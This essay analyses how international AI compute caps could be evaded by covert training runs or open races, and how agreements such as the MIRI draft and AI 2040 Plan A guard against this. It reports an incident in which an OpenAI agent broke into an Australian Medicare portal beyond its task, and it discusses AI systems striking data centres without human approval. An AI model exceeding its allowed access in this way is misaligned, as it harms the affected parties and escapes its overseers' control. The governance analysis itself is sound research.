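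A determined firm can still evade its regulator. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. It later agreed to pay $900,000 in a settlement. Going abroad to run a forbidden training job would be similar, except that satellites are easier to detect because other countries can track them in orbit.

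### A firm that cheats without its government's knowledge

Suppose a government licenses and regularly inspects its data centres and has no reason to suspect one firm, which trains a model above the cap and falsifies its job register. The run is not attributable to the state, and if the checks were reasonable, the state has not breached its duty to prevent such runs. Once officials learn of the run, however, they must act. Under a rule like Article VI, the state would be responsible for the run from the start.

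An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how late a firm and a government can learn about conduct abroad. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the Australian government considered the impact minor. The incident was not a compute violation, and nothing suggests that the US government was involved.

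Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a chronology based on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past agent activity. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 29 days after that. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

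Some of the delay had simple causes. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company sent its warning to a public mailbox that staff checked only once a day. At a parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

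The comparison with a secret training run is loose, because a firm is more likely to notice thousands of its own chips at work than one agent's visit to a website, and a firm that cheats deliberately won't report itself. But OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 38 days before the prime minister's office did, and a firm that discovered an unauthorized run by its own staff might be just as slow to tell anyone. In 38 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

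### A government that looks away

Suppose officials notice that a firm's power use doesn't match its declared work but decide not to inspect. They haven't instructed the firm to do the run, so it remains private. But if the agreement includes a duty to prevent such runs, the government has breached it. Other states would not have to prove that a minister knew about the run if they could show that the government should have known.

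The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Abdul Qadeer Khan, who headed a state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

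Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without government authorization. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him in person. In 2008, Khan said the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which the government denied. No court has settled what Pakistan's leaders knew.

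Even if Khan acted without authorization, that would be a weak legal defence for Pakistan. He ran a state body, and under the rule in the Caire case, a state can be responsible for the acts of an official who misuses his position. But Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is less clear which obligation his sales would have breached. The United States also had a reason not to press the matter, because it wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

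Khan's position makes his case a closer precedent for a state laboratory than for a private AI firm, but the later response is relevant to both. In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw private involvement in spreading weapons of mass destruction and to control the materials needed to make them. Other governments can check whether a state has and enforces such laws much more easily than they can discover what its leaders knew.

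### A government that secretly directs the firm

If a government secretly orders a firm to exceed the cap, the run is attributable to the state even if the firm is privately owned, because the state's instructions alone are enough for attribution. The order is also the official conduct of a state organ, so the government can't avoid responsibility by saying that the official who gave it exceeded his authority.

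Deniability therefore depends on hiding the evidence. An official can give the order in person, and the government can disguise its payments as ordinary research grants. Investigators may find the illegal run and still be unable to prove who ordered it. The agreed standards of proof discussed earlier would help if they included a rule about attribution. For example, the parties could presume that a state was involved if it blocked an inspection of the firm.

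### A subsidiary that rents chips in a third country

A company based in country A could set up a subsidiary in country B and have it rent chips in country C for a forbidden run. Unless one of the governments directed the run, it is not attributable to any of them. Country C can inspect the data centre and cut its power, but may not know who the real customer is. The subsidiary may have only a registered office in country B. The parent company and its managers are in country A, but that country's duty to prevent violations may not cover what the company does abroad.

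Companies already use subsidiaries in this way, in one example to buy AI services rather than chips. The Atlantic Council describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The subsidiaries could legally buy the services even though their parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military.

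The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with part of this problem by requiring each party to apply its criminal law to forbidden activities by its nationals anywhere in the world. This duty covers people but not companies. A similar rule for compute would let country A prosecute managers who were its citizens, wherever they had registered the subsidiary.

The next table compares the four cases, assuming that the agreement requires each party to prevent private violations.

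| Case | Is the run attributable under the 2001 articles? | Has a state breached its duty to prevent it? | Is a state responsible under a rule like Article VI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm cheats without its government's knowledge | No | No, if the government's checks were reasonable | Yes |
| Government looks away | No, unless officials did more than that | Yes | Yes |
| Government secretly directs the firm | Yes, if others can prove it | Yes | Yes |
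| Subsidiary rents chips abroad | No, unless a government directed it | Perhaps the host country; the parent's country only if the duty extends abroad | Yes, but the countries may dispute which one |

### Remedies and their problems

The most direct remedy is domestic licensing. Governments would license data centres above a certain size and require operators to identify their customers and report large runs. This would also give a government the information that, in RAND's model, it needs to convince a rival that its companies are complying.

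But a licence restrains a firm only as far as the government enforces it. A state that wants to ignore violations can license a favoured firm and never inspect it, and strict rules in one country may drive firms to another. Even an honest regulator may depend on what firms report about themselves, because few regulators could afford to repeat a review like OpenAI's. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to review its records for similar incidents.

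Personal liability would make cheating less attractive to managers whose firm has little to lose. In the earlier example of a nearly bankrupt firm, personal penalties worth another 60 would reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 88 to 50 per cent. American export controls already work partly this way. According to a law-firm advisory on Mondaq (2026), individuals can face up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. Civil liability generally doesn't depend on intent, and even foreign data-centre operators may be liable for restricted chips that their tenants bring in.

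Prosecution still requires a willing government. A government that secretly ordered a run won't punish the managers who carried it out, and Khan's pardon shows how easily a state can protect someone who could implicate it. Harsh penalties could also discourage honest managers from reporting an accidental violation. Lighter penalties for prompt disclosure would help, as long as firms couldn't use them to excuse a run they had planned.

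The strictest remedy is a treaty rule that makes each state responsible for all training on its territory. Other states would then not need to prove that the state directed, controlled or knew about the training. The rule would also settle most of the dispute about foreign subsidiaries, because the country with the data centre would be responsible for the run. That country is usually best placed to stop it.

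Governments could reasonably object that the rule punishes them for violations they tried hard to prevent. A country that rents data centres to many foreign firms would take on a large risk for customers it barely knows, and might refuse to sign. The rule could also make concealment more attractive, because a government that found a forbidden run could not report it without admitting its own breach.

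The treaty could reduce the penalty if a state reported the run and stopped it within, say, ten days of discovering it. But a state that had secretly ordered the run could wait for the run to finish, claim to have just discovered it and shut down the data centre. The state would then receive the lighter penalty and could keep a copy of the model.

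## How proposed agreements guard against both routes

Two detailed proposals guard against sneakout and breakout in different ways. The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. AI 2040 Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let development continue under close monitoring and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Under Plan A, the monitored stock of chips keeps growing while governments limit capabilities and dangerous algorithms, so it isn't strictly a compute cap. But a state could still cheat in secret or abandon the deal and race.

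### The MIRI draft

Under the draft, anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and larger ones are forbidden. Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ ceiling slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

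The main defence against sneakout is to find the world's AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power data, mandatory reports and inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. MIRI has since added a limit on chip memory. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because devices for checking a chip's work remotely are at an early stage of development.

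Scher and colleagues defend the search for existing chips against critics who think it is unnecessary because new chips will soon far outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, whatever their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

The draft restricts research partly to keep monitoring manageable. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the smallest cluster inspectors had to monitor would shrink just as fast. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

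The restrictions would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, but inspectors couldn't do this check at secret sites.

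The draft does less about breakout. A state that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips, and Scher and colleagues trust that verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop it. Verification mainly makes it faster to detect and confirm a race, so stopping one depends mostly on political will. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will even to adopt the agreement, and propose starting with transparency measures and tightening the rules in stages.

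A long halt also makes a small covert project more valuable. One contributor to the online discussion of Plan A pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage while legal projects kept growing, but might give a large one if the world had dismantled its chip supply chain. On the working figures used earlier, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's ceiling in about seven hours. In a year, they could do more than a thousand times as much computation as the largest permitted run.

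Scher and colleagues name covert state projects and countries that never join as the two main threats to the agreement. They think leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Fear of a rival's sneakout could therefore lead a country to break out.

### AI 2040 Plan A

Plan A begins with an inventory of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is a sympathetic account by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text. It says the United States and China could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and sales records would lead to many of the rest. Each country would move its traced chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. Auditors at the chip factories would make sure new chips went to the same sites.

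The plan also estimates that if China began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (80 per cent confidence interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The plan assumes a deal several years from now, when the world will have many more chips. Its median estimate of a secret project's compute is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That many could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, roughly 20,000 times the MIRI ceiling.

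Plan A can tolerate a larger hidden project because the legal projects would be much larger. Even if 1.4 per cent of the world's compute were hidden, the monitored projects would have about 70 times as much. Plan A describes a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam and argues that it would probably fail. A dam would be a good hiding place because it could supply power that never appeared in a utility's records and plenty of water for cooling.

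According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) and gain a decisive lead. A secret breakthrough in algorithms could shorten that time. One reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier appear to be rare. The team says it is still very uncertain about its model of covert projects.

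Plan A also requires companies to publish their AI research. This would make it harder for any of them to build a private lead, but a covert project could read everything they published. Regulators could ban companies from using a dangerous method after it was published, but the covert project would already know how it worked.

The growing stock of chips makes breakout more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the racers might have ten or even a hundred times more compute than when it began. He wants governments to destroy the data centres built after the deal, so that everyone returns to roughly where they were before it.

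Plan A therefore places American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese data centres in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

### Would governments carry out the threat?

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material piled up in a city threatened by fire. By his reading of the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600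 times as fast). Both are shorter than the eight weeks that the governments in the earlier example needed before they could respond.

Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction solves this problem. A cheater might copy its model and algorithms elsewhere before anyone reacted, or send troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate matters further, because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them when necessary.

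His greatest concern is that governments would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. If the United States broke the deal, the same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own. Losing both sets of data centres would also leave China further behind. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but each country also keeps a reserve, based on its share before the deal, that the other can't threaten. If only those reserves survived, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States.

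Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because factories and robots could quickly replace them. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to zones that the rival can attack. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat to attack would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He suggests, as a possible fix, that AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval after a violation, but a false alarm could then be ruinous.

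In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this vulnerability could itself start a conflict. Unlike nuclear forces, these data centres could not survive a first strike, so a government that expected to lose its own might attack first. Radar can also detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training method was dangerous.

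### What would keep states in the deal?

Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but Friedman argues that it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A offers China algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States may refuse to give, but a deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to China.

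According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years intact. The estimate was for Plan A, but it is a bad sign for a halt that may need to last for decades.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which defends the plan against another critic, argues that China would join because it would otherwise keep falling behind, which it would find worse as AI became more powerful. It adds that any later race would be easier to manage because the two countries would already have the means to coordinate a slowdown. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet officials did during the Second World War, even while the Soviet Union spied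 on the Manhattan Project.

These replies explain why states might join an agreement better than why they would stay in it. The wartime alliance broke down soon after its common enemies surrendered, and China's reason for joining would weaken as it caught up. Astral Codex Ten argues more convincingly that the plan should achieve its aims within a decade or two because such agreements often fall apart. If the agreement collapsed, several years of safety research would still be useful, although the race that followed would be faster.

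The verification technology is also unfinished, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track, yet the scenario reaches near-complete accounting of the world's compute in about three years. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that work on converting data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them is only partly under way. Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

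### How a defence against one route affects the other

Reducing declared stocks makes a breakout slower, but it can also make a sneakout more rewarding. Suppose a dangerous model requires 600,000 chip-months of work, as in the earlier example of a six-month run, and a cheating state has 10,000 hidden chips. Its secret run takes five years regardless of the size of declared stocks. A rival with 100,000 declared chips can match the finished model in six months. If the agreement has cut the rival's stock to 10,000, matching the model takes five years, so the cheater's lead is ten times as long. But the same cut to the cheater's declared stock lengthens its breakout from six months to five years. The cuts are therefore worthwhile if inspectors are likely to find the hidden chips during those five years.

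Davidson leans towards pausing hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved safe, but they would be reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. But algorithms can leak to covert projects much more easily than chips can, so he suggests better security, and algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on hardware that a covert project wouldn't have. He also acknowledges that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning nobody can read.

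A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a similar plan that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but not try to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years, and someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

Intrusive inspection makes a sneakout riskier, but it may lead a cheater to leave the agreement openly instead. In the decision model above, this happens only if an open race is already more attractive than compliance. Negotiators therefore have reason to make breakout unattractive before they tighten inspections.

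Gathering chips in a few places helps inspectors account for them, but it also gives a state that decides to race a large fleet in one place. With 100,000 chips in one well-connected building, the state might start an efficient run within hours, although its rivals would know which building to attack. If the same chips were spread over a hundred sites, the state would first have to move them or link the sites.

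In the table, "argued" means the effect rests on reasoning or a model, and "partly demonstrated" means some evidence from experiments or history supports it. No agreement has yet tested any of these measures on AI training.

| Measure | Effect on sneakout | Effect on breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Cut declared stocks | Makes hidden chips more valuable (argued) | Slows the race (argued) |
| Let monitored compute grow | Makes hidden chips a smaller share of the total (argued) | Speeds up the race (argued) |
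| Gather chips in a few sites | Makes diversion easier to detect (argued) | Makes it easier to start, and easier for others to attack (argued) |
| Track new chips | Keeps the hidden stock from growing (argued) | Helps outsiders estimate the finishing date (argued) |
| Limit connections between chips | Slows secret training at declared sites (argued) | Forces the state to refit its network first (argued) |
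| Inspect intrusively | Deters or detects cheating at declared sites (partly demonstrated) | May push a cheater to leave (partly demonstrated) |
| Restrict research | Keeps the hidden site needed for a violation from shrinking (argued) | Makes a secret algorithmic lead less likely (argued) |
| Publish research | Gives hidden projects better methods (argued) | Reduces private leads, but leaves banned methods ready to use (argued) |
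| Put new data centres within a rival's reach | Gives a state more reason to keep a secret reserve (argued) | Deters a race if the threat is credible (argued) |

The evidence about inspection is limited to Acton's list, the simulated tests of power meters and North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice. North Korea is only one case, so it can't show how often inspections drive a state out of a treaty. The evidence on chip tracking is discouraging so far, because so many chips have been smuggled past American export controls.

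Some measures work better together. For example, governments could gather chips in a few sites but connect them only in small groups. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to check, and a state attempting a breakout would first have to rebuild its network, which would give other governments early warning. The permitted connections would have to become slower over time, as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.
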